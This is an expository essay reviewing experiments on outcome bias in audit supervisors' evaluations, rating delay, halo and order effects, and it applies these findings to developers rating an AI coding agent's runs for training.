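Auditors examine a company's accounts for misstatements, which may be honest errors or fraud. Professional standards require them to be skeptical, so they are supposed to investigate when some of the evidence doesn't fit. This takes time and can annoy the client, and most oddities turn out to have an innocent explanation. An auditor can therefore be right to investigate but find nothing wrong and go over budget.

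*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) tested how supervisors rate this kind of work. In the study, 96 audit seniors from one international firm, about two-thirds of whom had evaluated junior staff before, read about Sam, a junior auditor checking the revenue of a sporting goods division. Sam notices that the revenue doesn't fit other facts about the business, investigates, and learns that the division has outsourced some of its work overseas. In one version, the accounts are correct. In the other, the overseas operation has been recording revenue too early, and Sam has found a significant misstatement.

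In a replication also called *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) gave the case to 89 seniors from two large firms. These seniors had more experience than the first group, with an average of 3.9 years in auditing and eight staff evaluations each. In this version, revenue had grown by 7% while the division's workforce and production space had each shrunk by about 20%, which is a good reason to investigate. The seniors rated Sam's overall performance from −5 (below expectations) to 5 (above expectations), with 0 meaning Sam had met them.

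| Study and condition | Average rating, no misstatement | Average rating, misstatement found |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, supervisor kept informed | 1.69 | 3.18 |
| 2019, all participants | 1.65 | 3.26 |
| 2019, no explanation in the budget file | 1.63 | 3.17 |
| 2019, explanation in the budget file | 1.67 | 3.35 |

The gap in 2019 was 1.61 points, or about 0.97 standard deviations when calculated from the published figures. This is similar to the effects in the replication of the bypass experiment. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but nothing here suggests that professional experience protected the auditors. The 2019 seniors were more experienced than the 2016 seniors but did no better.

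Sam's ratings were above zero in every condition, so these supervisors didn't think an investigation that found nothing was bad work. But a lower positive rating can still hurt an auditor's career. According to Brazel and his co-authors, audit firms combine each person's evaluations into a yearly one and rank staff against others with the same experience, and those rankings affect raises and promotions.

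### Approval beforehand

The 2016 experiment varied how much Sam had consulted the supervisor, from keeping them informed to discussing the matter at length. Consultation improved Sam's ratings but did not effectively reduce the difference between finding a misstatement and finding nothing. Schaefer and Brazel, in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, add that the difference remained even when the evaluators had approved the extra work themselves and might have been expected to defend it. The prospect of strong backing from the client's audit committee, which should have shielded the team from some of the costs, didn't remove it either.

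So prior approval seems to earn some goodwill whatever the result, but it doesn't seem to make supervisors judge the decision by what they knew when they approved it. Brazel and colleagues explained this by proposing that supervisors rate Sam as though Sam should have known all along whether there was a misstatement. They wrote that the right standard is "not what they found, but what the evidence suggested they might find".

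In the replication, supervisors who read that Sam had found nothing saw less benefit in the investigation. Those who saw less benefit were more inclined to call the hours "lost time" than a "normal cost" of an audit, and those who leaned toward "lost time" gave lower ratings. This fits the idea that the result changes how supervisors see the cost, though, as in the flood experiment, some may have settled on a verdict first and found reasons for it afterwards.

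Brazel and colleagues then tried to correct the effect with better records. Half of the seniors saw a note in the budget file that described the mismatch in the figures, cited the auditing standards that called for a response, and listed the extra tests. As the table shows, the note made almost no difference to the ratings. It may have made supervisors slightly more willing to treat the overrun as a normal cost when Sam had found nothing, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.058 on a one-tailed test).

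The researchers concluded that the outcome effect is very robust, and reported that they had replicated it in three studies without reducing it. The evidence against this remedy is weaker. Each of the four groups had only about 22 people, and the published results give a 95% interval for the note's effect on the gap that runs from a cut of about 1.3 points to an increase of about 1.6, so the study could have missed a useful improvement. Also, 17 of the 89 participants answered incorrectly when asked whether they had seen a detailed explanation, and most of them thought they had seen one when they hadn't.

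Another remedy did work. In *A matter of perspective*, Brown and Millar (2023) prompted some audit supervisors to take the junior auditor's point of view before the performance review. When a junior's justified investigation had found nothing, these supervisors rated the junior higher than unprompted supervisors did. An agent's log holds much the same information as the budget note, so a developer who wants fairer ratings may need to do more than make the log available.

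### Penalty or missing reward

The supervisors weren't obviously wrong to prefer the Sam who found a misstatement. The question was about overall performance, and finding a misstatement is useful. A supervisor might also reason that finding one proves the tests were competent, whereas finding nothing could mean that Sam missed something. Still, Sam had no control over whether the division had misstated its revenue, and both versions described the same reasons for looking.

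Calling the lower rating a penalty is also problematic because the 2016 and 2019 experiments compared an investigation that found something with one that found nothing. To know whether the second Sam lost anything by investigating, we also need to know how Sam would have been rated for ignoring the mismatch.

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues addressed this in two experiments with practicing auditors, which separated the effects of investigating, finding a misstatement and going over budget. They too found that supervisors gave higher ratings to auditors who found a misstatement. But their evidence suggests that supervisors don't penalise auditors for an investigation that found nothing or for the budget overrun that comes with it. They concluded that auditors benefit from being skeptical.

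The disagreement matters because it changes what a sensible junior auditor would do. Take the 2019 averages, 3.26 for a find and 1.65 for an empty investigation, and suppose that ignoring the mismatch would have earned a 2. If p is the chance of finding a misstatement, investigating gives the better expected rating only when

3.26p + 1.65(1 − p) > 2

which means that p must be above about 22%. If ignoring the mismatch would have earned only a 1, investigating is better even if it never finds anything. Marshall and colleagues' results point to the second situation, while Brazel and his co-authors believe that auditors are often in the first.

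Few investigations are likely to find much. In an early version of a later study by Brazel and his co-authors, 26% of the participating auditors said they had never detected a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. Juniors' expectations of their supervisors also matter, even when they are mistaken. The 2016 study found that auditors in the field expect an investigation's outcome to affect their ratings. An auditor who expects a poor rating for an investigation that finds nothing may avoid the next one without learning how the supervisor would have reacted.

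### Rewarding justified checks

The obvious solution is to reward people for justified investigations that find nothing, which Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer call "costly skepticism". They tested this in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (2021). In the first experiment, 112 audit seniors imagined that they had investigated a client's depreciation figures, found no misstatement, gone over budget and irritated the client. Their manager then rated half of them "exceeded expectations" and the other half "met expectations".

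Next they examined the client's sales, which had risen by 9% while measures such as the number of customers had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%. Auditors without the reward were more likely to want further work when the mismatch was severe (70%) than when it was small (35%). The rewarded auditors were about equally likely to want further work at every level, and only 44% did when the mismatch was severe, although they had noticed the problem as well as the others had. When it was severe, 53% of them planned to mention it to their manager, compared with 79% of those without the reward.

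The researchers think the reward came as a pleasant surprise and the auditors decided to quit while they were ahead. Rewarded auditors expected their manager to rate their next piece of work lower than they thought it deserved. The evidence for harm is thinner than this explanation may suggest. Rewarded and unrewarded auditors were about equally likely to investigate overall, and with only about 18 people in each group, the 26-point difference at the severe level could be chance. The evidence for harm comes largely from a statistical analysis that links the reward to feeling ahead of one's peers, and that feeling to less investigation.

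Two further experiments make the explanation more plausible. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* describes one with 36 professional auditors and 52 graduate students in accounting. The professionals reacted to the reward as before, but the students became more likely to follow up on warning signs. Brazel infers that working auditors have learned to distrust such rewards, though students differ from auditors in other ways, so the comparison can't prove this. In the last experiment, half of the 71 students read that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism, and this produced a larger increase in investigating.

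A single generous rating may therefore do little good, or even some harm, if people expect the usual treatment to return. To find out which supervisors give such ratings reliably, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer (2025), in *Who Rewards Appropriate Levels of Professional Skepticism?*, asked 127 supervisors to rate a junior auditor whose justified investigation had found nothing. Supervisors gave higher ratings if they tended to suspend judgement until they had the evidence, and if they believed their own audit partner would approve of the investigation. NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* adds a third factor, experience of workplaces where junior and senior staff consult each other.

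The finding about workplace culture looks more secure than the one about personality. With 19 possible factors examined, about one could have looked significant by chance. An earlier analysis, apparently of the same survey, found no effect of a supervisor's general skepticism, but it did find that how supervisors expected their own bosses to react mattered. If the same holds for people who review agents, a company that complains about slow runs may get reviewers who mark agents down for checking, regardless of its written guidelines.

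### What an agent would learn

Suppose the coding agent asks to test the customer merge on a copy of the database before running it on the live one, and the developer agrees. The test takes forty minutes and finds nothing, and the merge works. That evening, the developer rates the run and takes off a point because it was slow. Judging by the audit studies, the developer's earlier approval won't reliably prevent this penalty. If the company then trains the agent on these ratings, it is teaching the agent to skip the test.

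This is an inference, because the experiments in this section had people rating other people, not AI agents. Developers may be more or less forgiving of software than of junior staff. The quit-while-you're-ahead reaction also depends on what auditors believe about their managers, and an agent may have no equivalent beliefs. The simpler risk remains even without such beliefs, because training an agent on ratings is meant to make highly rated behaviour more common.

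How much of a markdown would it take? Return to the thousand database changes, where careful changes succeeded 95% of the time and careless ones 80%. Assume that the whole difference is due to the checks. Out of 100 changes, checking then prevents 15 failures, makes no difference to 80 changes that would have succeeded anyway, and fails to save the other 5. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let c be the amount that the reviewer takes off a successful run because its checks found nothing. The total scores are

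with checks: 15 + 80(1 − c) = 95 − 80c

without checks: 80

Checking earns more as long as c is below 15/80, or about 0.19. An agent trained on these scores would keep checking unless the reviewer was quite harsh, because failures would also lower its score.

The margin almost disappears when failures are rare. If careful changes succeed 99.9% of the time and careless ones 99%, checking prevents 0.9 failures per 100 changes and finds nothing in 99. The limit for c falls to 0.9/99, or about 0.009, so a reviewer who takes off 1% for a slow but successful run would reward the agent for skipping its checks. Scoring failures far below 0 would widen the margin, which makes sense for a live database, where one failure can do far more harm than a success does good.

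The calculation also assumes that careless runs get full marks when they succeed. A reviewer who sees in the log that the agent skipped the test can deduct marks, which changes the incentive as much as leniency towards empty checks does. But the reviewer has to look for a missing step in a run that gave no one a reason to complain.

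## Rating work at once or days later: the videotaped lecture experiments

The audit supervisors knew how Sam's investigation had turned out. A developer who rates Monday's merge on Friday may also know the result, but has to remember what the agent did. Memory could change the rating even if the developer hadn't heard the result. In the 1980s psychologists measured the effect of delay by showing people a recording of someone at work and having some rate it immediately and others days later. In most of these experiments, viewers never learned an outcome, such as whether a lecturer's students had passed an exam.

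Several of the experiments used the same eight tapes, in which drama students played psychology graduate students giving lectures of five to seven minutes. The scripts varied in clarity and in whether the lecturer answered questions or dodged them. Experts scored each lecture on eight qualities, such as preparation and rapport with the audience. Researchers treated the experts' average scores as correct and measured how far each viewer's ratings differed from them.

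The bypass and audit experiments had no such benchmark, so they could show that people rated the same work differently but not which rating was more accurate. The experts' scores are an imperfect benchmark, because experts may share the viewers' preconceptions about what good lecturers are like. But *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-Based Performance Evaluations* (Tallarigo, 1988) reports a median correlation of 0.84 between the experts' scores and the quality that the scripts were meant to produce.

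### Accuracy lost over days and weeks

Robert Heneman and Kenneth Wexley (1983) used a longer recording, of a production supervisor dealing with subordinates. According to Heneman's *The Effects of Rating Format and Rater Training on Performance Rating Accuracy* (1984), some of the 180 business students saw the full 55 minutes, and others saw only 60% or 20% of the important incidents. They rated the supervisor after delays of up to three weeks. Their ratings were less accurate after longer delays and when they had seen fewer of the incidents.

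An experiment by Rush and colleagues (1981), which Heneman also describes, helps separate the effect of delay from the effect of knowing the outcome. 144 students watched a videotape of the leader of a problem-solving group. Some then heard that the group had come second best out of 24, some heard that it had come second worst, and some heard nothing. Students who answered questions about the tape 48 hours later were less accurate than those who answered at once, and this loss did not depend on what they had heard about the group's result or on how good their memories were.

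Heneman took these findings as evidence that rating staff once a year is futile. A three-week laboratory study is weak support for that conclusion, since a real supervisor sees the same person repeatedly. Researchers also disagree about what some of the experiments found. Heneman counts a 48-hour study by Nathan and Lord (1983) as another case of lost accuracy, while Tallarigo says it found no clear effect of delay.

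### Four kinds of error, and the halo effect

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure accuracy. In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach divided the error in a set of ratings into four parts, and delay need not affect them all equally. Suppose a reviewer scores two of the coding agent's runs from 1 to 5 on how well it planned and how well it checked its work.

| | Planning | Checking | Average |
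|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's run, expert | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Monday's run, reviewer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wednesday's run, expert | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wednesday's run, reviewer | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Cronbach called the first part elevation, the error in the overall level. The reviewer's four scores average 4 and the expert's average 3, so the reviewer is one point too generous. Differential elevation is the error in the differences between runs. Here it is zero, because the reviewer and the expert both rate Monday's run two points higher.

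Stereotype accuracy concerns which qualities are generally strong or weak. The expert thinks that the agent plans better than it checks, by 3.5 to 2.5 on average, while the reviewer sees no difference. Each of the reviewer's averages is therefore half a point out once the general generosity is set aside. Differential accuracy concerns the particular strengths of each run. The expert sees a gap between planning and checking on Monday but not on Wednesday, and the reviewer misses this, which adds another error of half a point. The squares of the four errors add up to the average squared error of the individual scores:

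1² + 0² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.5 = (0² + 2² + 1² + 1²) / 4

This reviewer shows a halo effect, in which a general impression of someone's work influences ratings of separate qualities. Monday's run seemed good overall, so the reviewer also gave its checking a 5. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rating. Heneman notes that a manager choosing whom to promote needs the right ranking, while one assigning people to jobs needs to know each person's strengths. Similarly, a developer could use these scores to pick the better run as a training example. But they would be useless for teaching the agent to check its work, because the reviewer gave Monday's mediocre checking full marks.

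### Why a rating can improve overnight

Murphy and Balzer's *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations* (1986) found that ratings made from memory the next day showed more halo than immediate ratings but were also more accurate. The study used two groups of 46 and 36 students. Each student watched four of the taped lecturers, rating two immediately and two the next day. One would expect the delay to reduce accuracy as well as increase halo, because people tend to forget details sooner than general impressions.

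Tallarigo reports that the improvement was in stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy. These are the two parts of accuracy that depend on telling qualities apart, which is where halo caused errors in the example above. Murphy and Balzer suggested that a general impression may preserve more of what is true about a lecturer than a fresh memory full of irrelevant details.

The tapes may explain much of this. When Tallarigo used them, the experts' scores for different qualities had an average correlation of about 0.95, so a lecturer who was good at one thing was nearly always good at the rest. Suppose a lecturer deserves a 4 for both preparation and speaking, but loses her place once. A viewer may give her 4 and 3 right after the lecture, but forget the slip by the next day and correctly give her 4 and 4. Tallarigo found that ratings with more halo had better differential accuracy when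 the lecturers' real qualities were most closely linked, and mostly found no such relationship otherwise.

An agent's run can be much less uniform than a lecture. The agent may read the tables carefully, write a sensible plan and then run the merge on the wrong database. A reviewer who remembers only that the run was generally competent has forgotten the most important command.

Treating halo as a sign of careless rating is also risky. Tallarigo's viewers gave ratings of different qualities that correlated at about 0.8, which looks like a strong halo effect, but 88% of the viewers saw less connection between the qualities than the experts did. *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, a critical review, found that researchers had no agreed definition of halo and that their measures of it were unrelated to measures of accuracy.

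### A week with little change

Tallarigo ran the broadest test of delay with these tapes. The main analysis covered 293 people, nearly all psychology students, who each watched four lecturers without taking notes. He randomly assigned them to rate the lecturers at once or after one, two or seven days. The table gives the average size of each error.

| Type of error | At once | One day | Two days | Seven days |
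|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Differences between lecturers | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Generally strong and weak qualities | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Each lecturer's own strengths | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Of 11 measures of rating quality, only two changed reliably. One was the error in the rated differences between lecturers. The other was the gap between how closely the ratings linked the lecturers' qualities (halo) and how closely those qualities were really linked. Both were worse after two days than after one, but neither rose steadily with delay. The error in the overall level of the ratings was highest after a week, though the differences among the four groups could have been chance. The seven-day group had only 54 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss in rating quality. Tallarigo concluded that delays of up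 to a week had few strong effects.

This doesn't rule out the loss of accuracy that Heneman and Wexley found. Their 55-minute recording was about twice as long as four of the lectures together, their longest delay was three times Tallarigo's, and they measured the total distance from the correct scores on each item. Raters have little to forget after a short lecture. A long agent run with hundreds of commands is probably closer to Heneman and Wexley's recording, although nobody in these experiments rated an agent.

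A viewer's purpose may matter too. Murphy, Philbin and Adams, in *Effect of purpose of observation on accuracy of immediate and delayed performance ratings* (1989), had 182 people watch taped lectures either to rate the lecturer or to learn the material. They gave their ratings immediately or after one, three or seven days. Both the delay and the purpose affected accuracy. After long delays, people who had watched to learn gave more accurate ratings than those who had watched only to rate.

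Barnes-Farrell and Couture, in *Effects of Appraisal Salience on Immediate and Memory-Based Judgments*, found nearly the opposite. They showed people tapes of employees at work and made the rating task more prominent for some than for others. Delay had no overall effect on accuracy, but after a week the people who had been prepared for the task were more accurate. The two experiments used different recordings and instructions, and together they leave it unclear whether a developer who watches an agent in order to grade it will remember the run better than one who only wants to get the code merged.

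### Earlier and later work

The timing of a review also affects how much work seen earlier influences the rating. Murphy, Balzer and colleagues, in *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance* (1985), showed 82 people three lectures by the same lecturer. The first two were either both good or both poor, and the last was average. People who had seen the poor lectures rated the average one higher than people who had seen the good ones did. This is a contrast effect, in which work looks better or worse by comparison with what came before. When 71 other people rated the final lecture from memory a day later, the effect was weak and could have been due to chance.

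The next year, Murphy and a different group of colleagues reversed the order in *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986). This time 183 people saw the average lecture first, followed by two good lectures or two poor ones. Among people who rated the lectures after a delay, the average lecture got higher ratings from those who then saw good lectures than from those who then saw poor ones. This was the opposite of the previous experiment, in which seeing good lectures first had lowered the average lecture's rating relative to seeing poor ones first. The researchers suggested that people form a general impression of the lecturer and then more easily recall behaviour that fits it.

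Suppose the agent does a mediocre merge on Monday. On Friday, the developer may remember it as better than it was if the agent did excellent work for the rest of the week, or as worse if that work went badly. This can happen even if the developer has learned nothing new about what the merge did to the database.

Someone who has forgotten most of Monday's run can sensibly rate it by how the agent usually performs, and that may even be the best guess available. But the developer then counts the later runs twice, once in the ratings of those runs and again in Monday's rating. A training process that uses these ratings will have trouble learning what was different about Monday's run.

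Raters may also remember people's performance in general as better than it was. *Optimistic and Positivity Biases in Employee Ratings* (2015) studied assessments of 164 players at the youth academy of a German professional football club. Ratings of the players' remembered performance were higher than their actual performance through the season. The gap was larger when the rater was more experienced or had more information about the player. Coaches also learn other things during a season, including results, so the gap can't be attributed to delay alone.

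### Reviewers who put off bad news

Tallarigo chose when each person gave their ratings, but in most workplaces the rater chooses and may have reasons to wait. Benedict and Levine (1988), in *Delay and distortion*, studied this with 64 business students who had at least six months' experience as supervisors. The students took longer to evaluate moderately poor performers than moderately good ones, scheduled the poor performers' feedback meetings later, and inflated their ratings more.

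Having to give feedback made people wait longer and inflate ratings more. Women did both more than men, and the results suggested that this was especially true when they had to give feedback to poor performers. These findings come from a small group in a laboratory, but the pattern is familiar, since few people look forward to telling someone that their work was bad.

This makes ordinary records of ratings hard to interpret. If late ratings are unusually generous, the raters' memories may have faded, or they may have left the awkward cases until last and gone easy on them. Random assignment rules out the second explanation, so experiments like Tallarigo's are useful even when they find little.

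The choice of when to rate can also bias a set of verdicts before anyone forgets anything. Suppose an agent completes ten runs, of which six deserve a 4 and four deserve a 2. The developer rates the six good runs correctly the same day but leaves the four bad ones until Friday, then gives each a 3. The average rating is 3.6 instead of 3.2. If the company collects its training data on Thursday, the data include only the good runs, and the average is 4.

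Some of this reluctance may disappear when the worker is an AI agent, since the developer doesn't face an awkward meeting. But a messy run takes longer to review than a clean one, which is another reason to postpone the review. Benedict and Levine's experiment can't show how strong that motive would be by itself.

### Keeping a diary

The traditional remedy for a supervisor's poor memory is a diary of what each employee did, written at the time. A manager who has not kept one can try to reconstruct it from memory. Larsen's *Improving Memory* describes a recall exercise that Angelo DeNisi and Lawrence Peters (1996) tested with 230 managers and supervisors at an electronics company. Before rating someone, the managers spent up to 15 minutes writing down as many specific incidents as they could, good and bad. They were to describe each incident without judging it.

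Managers who did the exercise remembered more incidents and felt more confident in their ratings. They gave lower ratings overall, with larger differences between an employee's strengths and weaknesses, as one would expect if the exercise had reduced both leniency and halo. However, real employees have no expert scores to check the ratings against, so neither the lower, more varied ratings nor the managers' confidence proves that the ratings were more accurate.

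In Cisneros (1996), *The Effect of Diary-Keeping on Performance Appraisal Rating Levels*, keeping a diary moved ratings in the other direction. The study involved 72 students taught by a professor known for excellent teaching. One group had to record one good and one bad thing about the teaching in a daily diary. A second group rated the professor every week, and a third rated only the textbook. At the end of the course, the diary keepers gave the professor the highest ratings and the textbook group gave the lowest.

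Both results could mean that the ratings became more accurate, if the managers had been too generous and the students had been underrating an excellent teacher. Cisneros favoured this kind of explanation, but there was no benchmark to check the ratings against, and the diary might simply have made the students more lenient. Paying close attention to the professor may also have mattered, since the students who gave weekly ratings came second.

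A diary also contains only what its writer thought worth recording. Maurer and colleagues (1993) found in *Diaries, Checklists, Evaluations, and Contrast Effects in Measurement of Behavior* that both diaries and checklists were open to contrast effects, in which the same behaviour looked better alongside poor performers and worse alongside good ones. Keeping a diary did not reliably reduce this effect on the final ratings and could strengthen it. Checklists did somewhat better but did not remove the effect.

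### What a complete log changes

A complete log of an agent's run, unlike a diary, includes steps that nobody thought important at the time, so the developer need not rely on memory for what the agent did. A log also helps someone who watched only part of the run, like Heneman and Wexley's students who saw a fifth of the incidents. These benefits depend on whether the reviewer reads the log, and how well.

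An older experiment, recounted by Heneman, gives some reason to expect a benefit. Maier and Thurber (1968) asked 219 students to decide whether another student had cheated in an exam. Some watched a live role-play, some heard a recording of it and some read a transcript. Those who listened or read were more accurate than those who watched, and Maier and Thurber thought this was because they could go back over what the people had said. The actors' manner may also have misled those who watched, and that effect would be unrelated to memory.

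Rereading the log should also reduce the influence of later work on the rating, if that influence comes from selective recall. But if a good week also makes the developer read Monday's doubtful steps more charitably, rereading won't correct that. The lecture experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the people who gave delayed ratings worked from memory.

A reviewer with a log can still compare a run with the one before it. This contrast effect was clearest when people rated a lecture immediately, while the details were fresh. A halo effect can also persist through rereading, since a reviewer impressed by the plan may skim the checks.

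Reviewers can also miss mistakes in work they are watching. In a 1970 experiment by Gordon that Heneman describes, 118 managers watched taped sales conversations containing correct and incorrect behaviour. They accurately identified about 88% of the correct behaviour but only 74% of the incorrect behaviour. A second experiment with 46 marketing students gave nearly the same figures. A reviewer with a log has another chance to spot a bad command, but still has to recognise it as bad.

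Finally, even with a log, developers still choose when to review each run. A log may even make it easier to put off reviewing a messy run, since developers can tell themselves that nothing will be lost by waiting. A company could set the same review deadline for every run, and count the runs that still have no verdict before training on the rest.

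## Judging on partial or late results: order effects and a naval game with two AI advisers

With a complete log, a reviewer doesn't have to remember a run, but the run's results still arrive one at a time. After the customer merge, the developer might learn at three o'clock that the application works, at five that a customer can't find an invoice, and the next morning whether the billing job ran. If the developer reviews the run before all the results are in, they may give a result too much weight because of when it arrived, or trace it to the wrong step.

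### How a rating moves with each result

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, which describes how people revise a judgement as evidence comes in. They start with a rating and adjust it after each new piece of evidence. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives the version for judging a single claim, such as "this merge was safe":

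Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × s(xₖ)

Sₖ is the rating after the kth piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term s(xₖ) is how strong that evidence seems by itself, from −1 (strongly against the claim) to 1 (strongly for it). The weight wₖ is Sₖ₋₁, the rating before that evidence, if the evidence is against the claim, and 1 − Sₖ₋₁, the distance from that rating to the top of the scale, if the evidence is for it. The same negative evidence should therefore lower a high rating more than a low one. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues set out to test this prediction in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*.

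Suppose a developer starts undecided, at 0.5, and then learns of one good result and one bad one, each with a strength of 0.6.

Good, then bad: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.80, then 0.80 − (0.80 × 0.6) = 0.32

Bad, then good: 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.20, then 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.6) = 0.68

The developer knows the same two facts in both cases but concludes that the merge was probably unsafe in the first and probably safe in the second. This is a recency effect, in which later evidence counts for more than earlier evidence. The reverse is called a primacy effect.

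The gap between the two final ratings, 0.36, is the product of the two strengths (0.6 × 0.6), whatever the starting point. Two results with strengths of 0.2 would leave a gap of only 0.04. If all the results are good or all are bad, the model predicts no order effect, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) points out. Experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency effects when the evidence was mixed, and larger ones when the conflicting pieces were further apart in strength. The effects persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

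Under Bayes' rule, the order would make no difference, because multiplying the odds by each result's factor gives the same answer in any order. A good result that doubles the odds and a bad one that halves them bring the developer's estimate back to 0.5 whichever comes first.

A later result can still deserve more weight if it is better evidence. A billing failure on live data is stronger evidence about the merge than a passed test on a copy, whichever the developer hears about first. And if the company has switched the agent to a new model, the latest runs are the best guide to how it will behave in future.

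### Rating after every item or once at the end

The model's predictions also depend on when people give their ratings. As Qiao and Lagnado (2025) explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, for short, simple tasks Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency if people rate after every item and primacy if they rate only once, at the end. For complex tasks they expected recency either way, because people who can't hold all the evidence in mind update their judgment after each item instead.

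Hogarth and Einhorn had seen a similar difference when people estimated the average of a series of numbers. According to *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016), people who gave a new estimate after each number seemed to store a single value and move it partway towards the latest number. People who answered only at the end behaved more as if they had remembered some of the numbers and averaged them.

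Qiao and Lagnado tested the two ways of rating with a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. Their 159 participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with either side's evidence first. Some estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the rest only after each set of four.

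Those who rated every piece gave a final probability of 67% when the prosecution went last and 48% when the defence went last. Those who rated whole sets showed no reliable difference. In a second study, 93 people rated the first side's evidence piece by piece and the other side's as a whole. The gap shrank to about five points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Both results contradict the prediction that complex tasks produce a recency effect however people respond.

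Waiting removed the order effect but didn't make people better at combining the evidence, so Qiao and Lagnado's study doesn't show that reviewers should always wait and give one verdict at the end. The study also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty or innocent, and used Bayes' rule to work out from the answers what they should have believed. The people who rated every piece stayed close to these predictions. Those who rated whole sets and heard the defence last put guilt at 50%, when their own answers implied 63%.

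An average can also hide large differences between people. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) had participants guess which of two states was true from four signals and report their belief after each one. In the main comparison, three signals pointed one way and one pointed the other. If each signal is right 80% of the time, the opposing signal cancels one of the three, and the remaining two make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. That figure is the same whether the opposing signal comes second or last.

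Most participants showed almost no order effect. But a quarter to a third overreacted when the conflicting signal came last, and their final beliefs were 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when it came earlier. They often switched to the state that the evidence as a whole counted against. If reviewers of agents vary as much, a company might gain more from identifying those who overreact to late signals than from retraining everyone.

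Early evidence can also outweigh later evidence. In *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, participants judged whether a medicine was making a side effect worse while the link between the two grew stronger or weaker. When the task took place over a long period, those who saw the stronger link first judged the medicine more harmful on four of the five measures (d between 0.33 and 0.52). The short version of the task showed no order effect. However, a direct comparison of the two versions found no statistically significant difference on any measure, so the time span may not be the reason. Still, a developer who follows an agent for months may be influenced more by its first weeks than by its latest runs.

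### Four good months and a bad one

Hogarth and Einhorn also expected new evidence to have less and less effect over a long series, as people became committed to their view. Calk and Mowen (2006), in *Effect of Outcome Knowledge On Repeated Performance Evaluations*, tested this with accounting students who played a regional manager. The students read about a team that had to choose between two plans for cutting assembly costs, and worked through the figures themselves. Calk and Mowen kept only the students who made the same choice as the team.

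On each of five consecutive class days, the students received another month's results and rated the team from 0 to 100. One group saw results that beat expectations in all five months, while another saw results that beat expectations for four months and then fell short. Two more groups saw the opposite patterns.

The ratings hardly moved while the results stayed the same, but they changed sharply when the fifth month reversed the pattern. The published statistics imply that ratings fell by about 31 points after a bad fifth month and rose by about 17 after a good one. A good first month had led to ratings only about 15 points higher than a bad one. The team that had failed four times and then succeeded ended with a higher rating than the team that had succeeded all five times.

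These figures come from 20 students, five in each group. Calk and Mowen dropped three people to keep the groups equal, though they report that including them made no difference. Five ratings may be too few for anyone to become committed. A sudden change after four steady months could also be a real sign that something has happened to the team. That would justify some revision, but hardly a better final rating than a team with a perfect record receives.

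Calk and Mowen suggest basing changes in ratings on more than one result, for example by using a moving average. If an agent's last five runs scored 80, 80, 80, 80 and 50, the average is 74. A reviewer who looks mainly at the latest run would give a rating much closer to 50. They also suggest using a control chart, which shows whether the latest result falls outside the range of ordinary variation.

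### Cautious verdicts at the start of a series

A reviewer who works through a queue of separate runs faces another order effect. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, argue that judges avoid extreme verdicts early in a series. Someone who gives the first performance the top mark has no higher mark left for a better one, and someone who fails it must also fail every later performance that is equally poor. Judges therefore rate good work lower at the start than they would later, and bad work higher.

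In 1,836 matches of the top German football league, referees gave far fewer yellow cards in the first 15 minutes than later. Players may foul less at the start, so an experiment used recorded fouls. German referees judged ten scenes that experts had chosen because a yellow card would be justified about half the time. Referees who saw the scenes as a series, in match order, gave cards for 36.4% of them, compared with 47.3% for referees who judged each scene separately, in random order.

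In another experiment, judges rated a gymnastics routine as bad, average or good before seeing any others. Half of them expected to rate seven more. Of those who expected to rate only one, 57% called it bad or good, compared with 25% of those who expected to rate eight. This suggests that expecting later cases makes people cautious, even when they have no earlier ones for comparison. The groups may have been small, since one of the reported shares, 5%, could be a single judge out of twenty.

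85 students and 16 professors showed a similar pattern when they judged recordings of real oral exams. Good exams received an A 11.5% of the time when they came fifth, and never when they came first. Poor exams received an F 30.6% of the time when they came fifth and 22.4% when they came first. A developer who marks an agent's first reckless command of the day as "somewhat risky" may call the same command "unacceptable" by the afternoon. A company that trains on those labels would also be training the agent on each run's position in the queue.

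In an early test, the effect disappeared when judges gave all their verdicts at the end of the series. Unkelbach and Memmert doubt that this fully solves the problem, because people forget details and probably form private verdicts along the way. They also suggest judging each case on its own, but nobody had tested a practical way to get judges to do that.

### One mistake among fourteen images

These order effects may extend to people judging AI. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave the most weight to the latest outcome, and suggests that people who interact with an AI system repeatedly could develop the same habit.

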